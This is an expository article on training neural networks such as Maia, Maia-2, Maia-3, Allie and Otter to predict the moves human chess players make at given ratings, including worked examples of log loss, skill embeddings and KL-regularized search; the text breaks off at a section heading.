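# Training AI to predict how particular people would decide

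## Predicting a person's choice and finding the best choice are different tasks

Developers build most game-playing AI to win. A chess engine takes a position and returns the move most likely to lead to victory, and by 2005 the best engines had clearly overtaken the best humans. Fewer researchers train models to predict the move a person would actually play, including mistakes. That person may be anyone, a typical player of a given strength, or a particular individual. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, described this as replacing the question "What move should be played?" with "What move will a human play?" Most of the later work in chess followed from their model, Maia. Players now use such models for sparring and coaching, and chess sites use them to help flag games too strong to be human, according to Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal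 Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*.

### Two objectives

Both kinds of system learn a policy π, a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each possible action a in a situation s. An engine and a model of human play can even use the same network design, but they are trained to maximize or minimize different quantities.

For an engine, that quantity is the result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the expected reward of a policy as

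J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

the average total reward over H steps when the policy picks every action. In chess the reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss. Training for strength means finding the π with the largest J. Most engines add search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing an action. The basic version, as the Stockfish engine's own documentation explains it, tries each move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, and picks the move that comes out best against the opponent's best play.

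To predict people, researchers start instead from a record of N decisions, each pairing a situation sᵢ with the action aᵢ that somebody took. Behavioral cloning is training a policy by supervised learning to reproduce those actions. The usual yardstick is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Minimizing L means making the recorded human actions as probable as possible. The formula has no term for reward. Outside games, *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as the standard loss for teaching a robot to steer from recordings of a human driver.

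Robotics has influenced how textbooks present behavioral cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) bases the method on the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally, which is reasonable if the goal is to do a job well. The mathematics does not require this assumption, and Foster and colleagues allow the demonstrator to follow any policy, good or bad. But they still grade the learner by how close its expected reward comes to the demonstrator's. This test is too lenient for predicting a person, because two policies can earn the same average reward through quite different choices. The stricter test is fidelity, meaning how closely the model's behavior matches that of its target, the person whose decisions it is meant to predict.

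### A position with three legal moves

The two objectives can favor very different moves, as this invented chess position shows. A player is in check and has three legal moves: step aside with the king, block with a bishop, or capture the checking piece with the queen. The capture looks natural but loses the queen two moves later. The engine's value for each move is the score the player can expect if both sides play well afterward.

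| Move | Engine's value | Share of 1100-rated players choosing it | Share of 1900-rated players choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| King steps aside | 0.70 | 15% | 60% |
| Bishop blocks | 0.55 | 25% | 30% |
| Queen captures | 0.20 | 60% | 10% |

The figures 1100 and 1900 are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from results against other rated players. A player rated R_A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) against a player rated R_B. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available game points, and one rated 800 points higher, the gap between these two groups, about 99%. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) puts an intermediate player in the US Chess Federation at around 1200 and a local champion at around 2100, with online ratings running higher.

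A system built to win steps aside with the king no matter who is playing, but one built to predict the move has to know who the player is. For 1100-rated players, the policy with the lowest log loss is their column of the table, 15/25/60, which gives the highest probability to the worst move on the board. A program that played by that policy would score 0.36 on average, about half of the 0.70 available.

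Now take two rival predictors. The engine-based one gives the three moves probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the imitator gives 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60. Against 1100-rated players, using natural logarithms:

- engine-based: 0.15 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 1.90 + 0.60 × 3.00 = 2.31
- imitator: 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.60 × 0.51 = 0.94

A predictor that gave each move one chance in three would score 1.10, so here using knowledge of good chess gives worse predictions than guessing uniformly. Perplexity, the exponential of log loss, expresses a predictor's uncertainty as a number of equally likely moves. It is about two and a half for the imitator and ten for the engine-based predictor. For 1900-rated players, the engine-based predictor does better, with a log loss of 1.00 compared with 1.61 for the imitator.

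Most chess papers lead with a simpler measure, move-matching accuracy, which is the share of positions where the model's most likely move is the one the person played. On the weaker players, the engine-based predictor gets 15% and the imitator 60%. But accuracy depends only on which move the model ranks first. A predictor that gives the moves nearly equal probabilities of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 also reaches 60%, with a log loss of 1.08. *UniMaia* (2026), on a chess model that users steer with written prompts, usefully reports both accuracy and the probability given to the human move.

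The imitator's 0.94 is also the lowest that any predictor given only the players' rating and the board can reach on this position, because players with the same rating disagree. Similar variation limits scores in real chess, where even one player may choose a different move in the same position on another day. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) reached 57.1% with Maia-3, the latest Maia model. Dziwniel and Lu tested on newer games, using Maia-3's rules for choosing positions, and measured 57.88% for their own model and 57.46% for Maia-3.

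Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions like the invented one for *Playing Dumb*. In each, Maia-2, a model that takes the player's rating as an input, predicts a blunder at the lowest rating, then switches to the engine's best move as the rating rises and doesn't switch back. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's chances of winning by more than ten percentage points. On these positions, the predicted move was the best move about 14% of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89% for ratings from 1800 to 1999. They picked the positions for this pattern, so the figures don't show how common it is in ordinary play.

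The two tasks also require different information. An engine can value a move from the board alone, but a person's choice also depends on other things, such as how much time is left. Dziwniel and Lu found that people blundered 11.6% of the time in positions where they had under 5% of their clock left. In those positions, a model with access to the clock blundered 11.4% of the time, while a near-identical model without it played better than the people did, blundering only 9.5% of the time.

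### Why researchers study this in chess

Chess has all three properties that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted in a domain. Machines play it better than any person, so a model's own weakness need not limit which human skill levels it can match. The gap is now so wide that Stockfish's developers call it almost impossible to rate their engine on a human scale. Engines can also evaluate every human move, so researchers can measure how bad a mistake was as well as whether a model predicted it.

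Chess also leaves a record of decisions that few other human activities can match. The free site Lichess had published 7.9 billion rated games of standard chess by June 2026, with the players' ratings and, since April 2017, the time left on each clock. Even at a few dozen moves a game, that is hundreds of billions of decisions, each with its context.

The ratings measure skill on one scale from beginner to world champion. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo's system. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the average Lichess player was rated 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

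Most positions in real games occur only once, according to CSSLab, the Toronto group behind Maia. Even with a large record of games, a model therefore usually can't look up what people did in a given position and has to generalize from what they did in similar ones.

### Why a weaker engine does not make human mistakes

Weakening a chess engine until it loses about as often as a particular person doesn't make it good at predicting that person's moves. Chess sites have weakened engines this way for years, mostly by capping how far ahead they may search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, capped at depths from 1 to 15 half-moves (one player's move is a half-move). The versions matched human moves 33–41% of the time, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor even of fairly weak players. They also tested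 Leela, an engine that learns by playing itself, using snapshots saved at different stages of its training. The best snapshot matched 46% of moves, but none was suited to a particular skill level. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Maia, which was trained on human games, predicted human moves better than either engine.

The position with the check suggests why. An engine that looks one half-move ahead and counts pieces will always capture with the queen. An engine that looks four half-moves ahead finds that capturing loses the queen, so it never captures. No depth in between produces a 60/25/15 split, because a depth limit hides everything beyond a fixed distance and nothing nearer, whereas people overlook moves less consistently.

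Adding random moves does not help much either. Picking among the three moves at random would score 0.48 on average, better than the 0.36 of the 1100-rated players, who are drawn to the capture. Random errors can also occur where a person would rarely make one. In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, a user describes the weakened engine missing a checkmate in one move. Its settings let it search five half-moves deep, more than enough to find the mate, and the user thought the move it played instead was random.

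Maia predicted the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, even for gross errors such as leaving a queen to be taken. This is evidence against a possibility CSSLab had considered, that weak human play was just good play with random blunders mixed in. If that were so, no model could have learned to predict the blunders. Up to three-quarters of the gross errors went unpredicted, and some of those may well be noise, or habits of individual players that a model of players in general cannot pick up.

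### People in general, people at one level, one person

"What will a human play?" has at least three versions, and they need different data.

A model of people in general can be built from only situations and the choices people made in them, but it can be badly wrong about everyone. Pooling equal numbers of the 1100- and 1900-rated players above gives shares of 37.5%, 27.5% and 35%. That average has a log loss of 1.10 on the 1100-rated players, which is no better than blind guessing, compared with 0.94 for a model of players at their own level.

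A skill-conditioned model takes a rating as input and predicts what people at that rating do. Its training data must include a rating for every decision and enough decisions at every level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, one per 100-point band, on 12 million chess games each. Maia-2 replaced them with a single network. *Otter* (2026), which describes a competing model, reports that Maia-2 learned from 9.1 billion positions in 169 million games. Most online chess games are played by people with mid-range ratings, so Monroe and colleagues resampled their data to give all levels equal weight.

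Such a network usually represents skill with an embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for a skill level or a person. Maia-3 learns two lists of 128 numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, and blends them in proportion to the player's rating. The blend for a player rated 1100 is 78% the first list and 22% the second, and for a player rated 1900 it is 62% and 38%.

An individual model is fitted to one person's recorded behavior, so it needs data that identifies who made each decision, and one person never supplies much of it. Researchers therefore begin with a population model, which is fitted to people in general or to some group, and adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), for example, starts from Maia-2 because its skill embeddings, learned from many players, can be adjusted to fit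 one player. The more the person's choices differ from the group's, the more an individual model can improve on the population model. If one player rated 1100 always blocks with the bishop, a perfect model of 1100-rated players still gives that move a probability of only 25%.

### Predicting someone to beat them, or to help them

Ordinary chess search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, but real opponents often do not. According to Stockfish's documentation, a position the engine scores as worse may still end in a win against a weak player. A program can exploit such mistakes by using a model that predicts the opponent's moves.

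For the attacker, the value of the same check depends on who is defending. The attacker's expected score after giving it is 0.30 against the best reply, about 0.40 against 1900-rated players, and 0.64 against 1100-rated players, who make mistakes more often. If a quiet alternative would have kept the game level at 0.50, the check is a mistake against the stronger group and a good trap for the weaker one. The program still maximizes its own result, but it uses a model of the person instead of assuming perfect replies.

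A coach can use the same prediction to warn the player about the queen capture before it becomes a habit. Good advice also depends on predicting how the player will handle the moves that follow. Microsoft's *Project Maia* page notes that suggesting an advanced move to a novice may be dangerous, because the novice may not understand the resulting position. Suppose stepping aside with the king is worth 0.70, but only if the player follows it with five accurate defensive moves. If 1100-rated players score 0.40 after stepping aside and 0.50 after blocking with the bishop, the block is the better recommendation for them today, although the engine ranks it lower. A coach would also want to teach the defense, and a player who learns it will stop making the choices the model was trained to predict.

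## Training a model to play at a chosen level of skill

A coach who wants to predict what a 1500-rated chess player will do needs a model with a setting for that rating. Its developers must decide which games to train on, how to feed the rating into the network, and how much of each game to show it. The Toronto group made these choices differently in each of its three Maia models. Results from competing models have since revealed the drawbacks of some of these choices.

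### Choosing the games

Lichess keeps a separate rating for each time format, including bullet (about a minute per player), blitz (three to eight minutes) and rapid (eight to fifteen minutes). For the first Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded bullet and faster games, because players in them often care more about the clock than about good moves, and pooled the rest. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) used only rapid games. A player rated 1800 in rapid is much weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz, so pooling the formats groups players of different strengths under the same rating. Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games, so Maia-2 and Maia-3 imitate somewhat different players when both are set to 1500.

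The first Maia's training data also excluded all moves made after either player's clock fell below 30 seconds. People short of time may move almost at random, and the developers wanted decisions that reflected skill. The same rule was used for Maia-2 and Maia-3.

Some of the play that Maia-3's training data leaves out is predictable. Dziwniel and Lu trained a model of the same size that also receives clock information, and compared the two on 1.49 million positions. On the kinds of position that Maia-3's developers test on, the new model led by only 0.42 points. The lead grew when the test included blitz time trouble, and reached 1.34 points on the full set, which added bullet games. Under the most severe time pressure, it was 4.92 points. The models also differ in training data and method, so the clock may not explain the whole lead. But when Dziwniel and Lu shuffled the clock inputs so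 that they no longer matched the positions, 4.3 of the 4.9 points disappeared. Maia-3 had never trained on positions under such time pressure, and tests that exclude them can't reveal this weakness.

Researchers usually skip the first ten half-moves when they measure accuracy, because many players know their first moves by heart and a model can memorize them too. The results in *Otter* suggest that skipping these moves makes the test easier. Leaving them out would raise the Otter model's overall score from 55.2% to about 55.8%. The model matched 52.1% of moves in the first ten half-moves, compared with 55.8% in middlegames (half-moves 30 to 79) and 62.5% in endgames. A player may know an opening perfectly, but there are several respectable openings to choose from, and the board doesn't show which one this player likes.

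It also matters whether the filter applies to training or only to testing. Maia-2 never trained on the first ten half-moves, so it predicts moves there using what it learned from later positions. Monroe and colleagues kept the openings when they trained Maia-3 and dropped them only from the test.

The training data also has to be balanced by rating, because games from the crowded middle of the scale would otherwise dominate the loss. Tang and colleagues kept at most 20 games for each pairing of rating categories from every block of 20,000. This preserved the rare games between mismatched players, which the first Maia was not trained on, but left only 169 million of 5.14 billion games, about 3%. Monroe and colleagues sorted games into 22 rating bands and kept at most ten per band from each block of 20,000, or about 1% of the games.

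Rebalancing gives beginners and masters a fair share of the training, but it makes an average score harder to interpret. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a chess program guided by predictions of human moves, reports a separate test of Maia-3 on rapid games with the openings and time scrambles left in. Accuracy was 52.1% for players rated 900–1200 and 61.2% for those rated 2500–2800. The same model will therefore have a higher average score on a test set with more strong players. Even a balanced test set can have few positions at the extremes of skill. The one that Monroe and colleagues used for Maia-3's overall accuracy has only 205 positions from players rated above 2850, so the margin of error there is more than seven percentage points.

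### From nine networks to one

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took the simplest approach to skill by training nine separate networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. They used Leela's network design but trained it on human games instead of self-play games. They also removed the search, because even a small amount of looking ahead lowered the accuracy of the predictions by five to ten points.

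They then tested every network on every band. Unlike the weakened engines, each Maia network was most accurate on or near the band it was trained on. The 1100 network did best on players in the 1200s, at 50.8%, and the 1900 network did best on its own band, at 52.9%. The least accurate pairing, the 1900 network on 1100-rated players, scored 46%, which equaled the best engine result on any band.

Training a separate model for each skill level still takes relatively little computing power. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained seven such models on a desktop computer, using statistics on which moves tend to follow short sequences of earlier moves. The models don't take the board position as input and can propose illegal moves.

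The drawback of the nine networks is that nothing makes their predictions consistent with one another. Tang and colleagues give the example of a puzzle, rated 1500, in which Maia's 1100 network found a checkmate in one move but the stronger 1700 network did not. This makes little sense as a forecast of how players develop, even though people sometimes fail where weaker players succeed. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the best move rose steadily with rating in about 1% of positions for the nine networks and 27% for Maia-2's single network. The developers chose not to force Maia-2's share higher, in case real players don't improve smoothly in every position.

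Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns an embedding of 128 numbers for each. The embeddings enter through attention, the operation that lets a network combine information from different parts of its input. Maia-2 first turns the board into eight feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each pick out some pattern across the whole board. It converts each map into a token, the unit that attention works on. For each token the network computes a query and a key, both lists of numbers. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more information flows from the second to the first. Maia-2 shifts every query by an amount that depends on the two players:

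q* = q + (e_player, e_opponent) W,

where e_player and e_opponent are the embeddings for the two ratings, joined end to end, and W is a learned matrix. The features of the board stay the same at every rating, but the network combines them differently.

The opponent's rating affected the predicted move much less than the player's own. Changing the player's rating altered the prediction in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in up to 6%.

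On the games that the first Maia's developers had set aside for testing, Maia-2 averaged 53.25% accuracy across three skill groups, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia network. Tang and colleagues attribute 73% of the gain to the new design and 27% to more data, because a version of Maia-2 limited to Maia's source games achieved 73% of the gain. That probably overstates the design's contribution. One network for all levels can also learn from games between players in different bands, so the limited version still used many games that the nine networks could not. In a cleaner comparison that isolated the attention step, Maia-2's developers fed the same embeddings straight into the output layers, and accuracy fell by one point.

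Categories have awkward edges. Players rated 1499 and 1501 get different embeddings, while players rated 2000 and 2800 share one. Maia-3 avoids this by blending its two learned embeddings, the weak one for a rating of 0 and the strong one for 5000. For a rating k, the blend is

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

For a 1500-rated player, γ is (5000 − 1500) / 5000 = 0.70, so the player's embedding is 70% weak and 30% strong. If the first number were 0.2 in the weak embedding and −0.8 in the strong one, the first number in the player's embedding would be 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × (−0.8) = −0.10. Each 100-point increase in rating lowers γ by 0.02. No human is rated 0 or 5000, so the network learns the weak and strong embeddings only from mixtures of the two.

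The method comes from a competing model, Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon with collaborators elsewhere and described in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Allie's two ends stand for ratings of 500 and 3000, so the weak share for a 1500-rated player is (3000 − 1500) / 2500 = 0.60. This percentage is meaningful only within Allie.

Tang and colleagues had preferred categories because people's play doesn't change linearly as their ratings rise. A blended embedding does change linearly, but the layers after it can respond nonlinearly. Monroe and colleagues say that feeding in the rating as a plain number would have worked as well, and that they chose embeddings partly because a list of numbers can also represent an individual's style. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, the current engine can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600.

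### The board, the moves before it, and the clock

A chess engine needs little information about past moves, beyond what a few rules such as those on castling and repeated positions require. People carry plans from one move to the next, and their earlier moves give clues about what they are trying to do and how well they are playing that day.

The first Maia received the previous 12 half-moves as well as the board, which raised its accuracy by about three points. Maia-2 dropped the earlier moves because Tang and colleagues considered their effect small, and because a model that needs only the board trains faster and can handle puzzles that never came from a game. Later measurements suggest that the history was worth keeping. In a small version of Maia-3, adding the past seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and extending this to 31 positions gave no further gain. Accuracy rose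 most for the weakest players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players are the least consistent, so any extra clue about the player helps more.

Otter, a smaller model from August 2026, uses the last 20 moves and the clock. One part processes the board, another processes the list of moves, and attention links each square to the past moves most relevant to it. *Otter* compares three versions on 1.1 million positions, with equal numbers from each of 11 rating bands. The version given only the board and the ratings matched 47.61% of players' moves. Adding the past moves raised this to 52.85%, and adding the clock as well raised it to 55.23%. Both gains appeared in every band.

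Otter's 5.24-point gain from history is several times Maia-3's, but there are reasons to discount it. Otter's board-only version is a weak baseline. Maia-2, which also sees only the board, reached 53.25% in its own tests, though these used different games. Otter's test also includes the openings, where knowing the first few moves helps most. In the first ten half-moves, the full version beat the board-only version by 12.6 points. Most of the gain came from the most recent moves, since the full version still reached 54.03% with only the last five.

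Otter's two-point lead over Maia-2 also comes from an indirect comparison. Otter's score is for rapid games from February 2025, while Maia-2's is the one Tang and colleagues published for games from 2019, excluding openings and time trouble.

### Sixty-four squares

Maia-3 uses the same information better because the structure of its network matches the board more closely. Monroe and colleagues call the design Chessformer. It is a transformer, a network built mostly from layers of attention, with one token for each of the 64 squares. In Maia-2, each token covers the whole board. Allie represents a game as a sequence of moves, like words in a text, so its network has to infer where the pieces are from the moves.

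Each square's token starts as a list of 352 numbers. Twelve encode which piece, if any, is on the square now, with one number for each of the six piece types in each color. Another 84 do the same for the previous seven positions. The last 256 are the embeddings for the two players' ratings, which are the same for every square. To predict a move, the network scores every combination of starting square and destination.

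Attention by itself treats its tokens as an unordered collection, so designers have to add information about each token's position. Methods from language models usually use distance along a line, which can be badly misleading on a chessboard. If the squares form a single line from a1 to h8, those two corners are as far apart as possible, yet a bishop on one can capture a piece on the other in one move.

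Chessformer's answer is geometric attention bias. When the network works out how much square i should draw on square j, it adds a second term to the usual match between query and key:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Bᵢⱼ,

where d is the length of the query. B is a 64-by-64 grid with one number for every pair of squares, and it changes with the position. The network compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers and uses that list to mix a set of learned grids, 128 of them in the full-sized Maia-3:

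B = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + … + w₁₂₈T₁₂₈.

The grids T are the same for every position, but the weights w depend on the board. A grid that links squares a rook's move apart is useful only while rooks are on the board, and long-range links matter less when pawns block the center. In one example, with a white rook on c1, the query-key match picked out the important pieces and the bias picked out squares a rook could reach. Together they picked out a pinned black knight on c5.

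Among small models with about five million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the one with the new bias scored 55.4%, while those with two standard ways of encoding position scored 54.6% and 54.7%. A model with three million parameters and the new bias did as well as the larger ones without it.

Monroe and colleagues compared the main models on a test set that Zhang and colleagues had built from 2022 blitz games. The set has 884,049 positions and leaves out the first ten half-moves of each game and positions where the player was short of time.

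| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million across nine networks |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Maia-3, full size | 57.1% | 79 million |

The smallest Maia-3 nearly matches Allie with about one-seventieth of the parameters. The two oldest models may look worse here than they should. Maia-2 was trained on rapid games, but this test uses blitz games. Monroe and colleagues also list the first Maia as having no access to past moves, although its developers designed it to use them. If the test withheld those moves, that would have lowered its accuracy. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, scored 53.7% on the same positions when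 given the full list of moves, higher than both Maia-2 and the first Maia.

The rapid games in *Matilda* remove Maia-2's disadvantage, but Maia-3 still did better in every rating band. Its lead was 3.4 points for players rated 900–1200 and 9.2 points for those rated 2500–2800. Maia-2 puts everyone rated 2000 or more in a single category, which may explain part of the larger lead at the top. Model size also matters more for the stronger players. Going from the medium to the full-sized Maia-3 added 2.4 points in the higher band, compared with 0.2 in the lower one.

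Monroe and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of error. Weak play is simple enough for a small network to learn, but too inconsistent for any network to predict correctly much more than half the time. Strong play is more consistent but harder to understand, so bigger and better networks keep improving the predictions. If they are right, most of the remaining progress will come from predicting experts, because predictions of beginners are already close to the limit for a model that knows only a player's rating.

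### What a model set to play badly still encodes

When Maia-2 is given a low rating and predicts that the player will leave a queen under attack, the low rating may have stopped the network from detecting the threat, or the network may have detected it and still predicted a move that ignores it. In *Playing Dumb*, posted in November 2026, Jiao and colleagues tested which explanation is right, using their collection of positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low rating and the best move at a higher one.

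They began with 172 concepts that a short program can check from the board alone. Most concern a single square, for example whether the piece on it has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins and the safety of the king. For each concept they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the network's internal numbers whether the concept is present. If a low rating made the network represent threats less accurately, the probes should do worse at low ratings.

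The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, where guessing would give 50%. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating categories. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. Accuracy was about 93% even with the greatest mismatch, when probes trained at the highest rating were tested on the network at the lowest.

The next experiment tested whether this information was good enough to find better moves. Maia-2's final layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, turns 1,024 numbers from the rest of the network into a score for each move. Jiao and colleagues froze everything else and retrained this layer to choose the best move regardless of rating, separately for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. For ratings below 1200, the share of new positions in which the model picked the best move rose from 14.4%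 to 82.8%. At ratings where the original model chose wrong moves, the blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

Jiao and colleagues checked whether the retrained layers had become better at chess in general by testing each one on positions that involved other concepts. In every rating band except the lowest, the layers did worse on average than the original model. Layers trained only on the network's states at the highest rating still reached 80.0% when the rating was below 1200, which suggests that the retrained layers did not rely on special tricks for reading the low-rating states.

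In a further experiment, the researchers kept all the weights fixed and amplified internal features that tended to be active when a concept was present. Best-move accuracy below 1200 rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

So at least in these positions, Maia-2 at a low rating resembles a strong player guessing what a beginner will overlook, and it can reproduce the beginner's mistake even when it has the knowledge to avoid it. A teacher could reasonably use it to predict which move a student will play, but a predicted blunder isn't enough on its own to show that the student doesn't understand forks. A model's weak play at one setting is also poor evidence of how well it could play at another.

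Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 solves at high ratings, and for the retraining they kept only those where the best move deals with the concept in question. The 82.8% therefore does not measure how much chess knowledge is hidden at a weak setting in general. It is also not very surprising that the basic facts survive, because the layers that first process the board never receive the rating, and the later blocks add to those layers' output without erasing it.

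In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that probes of Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the board became more accurate as the rating rose. The accuracy of their probes for plainer facts, such as whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, hardly changed. A low rating may therefore weaken the network's representation of judgments, such as who is winning, but not of facts, such as which threats exist. The 172 concepts also leave out anything that requires thinking several moves ahead, where beginners and experts differ a great deal.

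None of this shows whether a human beginner also notices the threat and fails to act on it, or what happens when someone tells a language model to answer like a beginner. Jiao and colleagues make no claim about the language model case, where there is no rating to adjust and it is much harder to check what the model knows.

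## Matching human strength as well as human moves

A model that predicts the moves of 1500-rated players well may still play much better or worse than they do. It gives a probability for every legal move, and a program that uses it as an opponent has to use those probabilities to choose one move per turn. The two simplest ways of choosing can both change how strongly the model plays.

### Playing the likeliest move, or sampling

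A program can always play the move it predicts is likeliest. Suppose 60% of players at some level find the right move in a position, and the other 40% make eight different mistakes. The program then finds the right move every time, so it plays the position better than the players it imitates. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues gave this explanation in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* for why each of the nine original Maia networks plays above the level of its training games. They compared the 1100 network to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Mistakes that most of the group make do not average out. In the invented position with the check, where 60% of the 1100-rated players capture with the queen, always playing the likeliest move scores 0.20, less than the players' own average of 0.36.

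The other option is sampling, which means drawing a move at random according to the model's probabilities. If the probabilities were exactly right in every position, sampling would reproduce the group's average strength, but small errors in them can make play much weaker. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, gives the example of a model that puts 95% of its probability on the right move and 5% on odd blunders. Over 40 moves, it plays two blunders on average, and the chance of none is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

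The flaw hardly changes the usual measures of prediction. The right move is still the most likely, so accuracy stays the same. If the target never plays the odd blunders, they add −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to a log loss that is around 1.3 for the best current models. The harm comes from blunders that a player of the target's strength would not make. A 5% blunder rate isn't inhuman in itself. Dziwniel and Lu's time-aware model blundered on 5.2% of moves when they set its clock input to full.

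A model may give losing moves too much probability because it is uncertain, even when the players are not. Suppose nearly all masters can calculate that one of two captures loses. A network that can't distinguish the losing capture from the other minimizes its expected log loss by giving each 50%. That is a sensible forecast, but a program that samples from it will play the losing capture half the time.

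Sampling each move separately can also make a program inconsistent. In an earlier post, *Improving in chess is hard* (2025), Marcus described a bot that ignored an available tactic for many moves, then suddenly played it after an unrelated quiet move. If a model gives a sacrifice a 20% chance on each of ten turns, a program that samples from it has an 89% chance of playing the sacrifice at least once. A person who has decided against the sacrifice usually sticks to that decision until something concrete changes. Marcus made the bot more consistent by adding an input that marks which squares pieces have recently visited.

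Developers can compromise between the two options by lowering the temperature T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This makes rare moves rarer, whether they are blunders or brilliant. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that at low temperatures the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate. The strongest network, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, still seemed clearly weaker than those players in everything except bullet chess.

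### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues' remedy also takes the value of each move into account. It starts from a human policy τ, learned by behavioral cloning, and an estimate Q(a) of the value of each move a. It then looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

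The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(a) must therefore equal the same constant μ for every move:

Q(a) − λ ln(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ = μ.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each human probability by a factor that grows with the move's value. A move that people never play keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

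Here is the calculation for three moves with λ = 0.5:

| Move | Human probability τ | Value Q | exp(Q/λ) | τ × exp(Q/λ) | New probability π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.53, and the move people choose most often still gets more than a quarter of the probability. With λ = 5 the policy would be almost the same as the human one, giving the three moves probabilities of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. With λ = 0.1 it would play move C 98% of the time.

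Jacob and colleagues used this form for the board game Diplomacy. For chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position along the line, it follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + N(a)),

where N(a) counts how often the search has already tried that move from the position and N is the total for all moves. The search tries popular moves early and returns to those that turn out well. A move's final probability is its share of the tries, and a larger c keeps the result closer to human play.

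This search approximately solves a similar problem, with π and τ swapped in the KL divergence. In the three-move example, the swap would give probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, which favor the best move more strongly. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical for their purposes.

The researchers ran 50 tries per move on top of three of the original Maia networks. The table shows move-matching accuracy on players from each network's own rating band.

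| Network | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made predictions worse, but they used a standard engine's settings. The table shows that a little search helps when it stays close to human play, but that a low c lets the values override human habits. The best setting improved accuracy by 0.2 points for the weakest group and 1.1 for the strongest, which fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%.

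With well-chosen settings, the searching programs also won more than 85% of their games against the same networks without search, a gain of about 300 points by the Elo formula. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, so these games show that search adds strength but not whether it adds the right amount to match human players.

### Allie and the time people take to think

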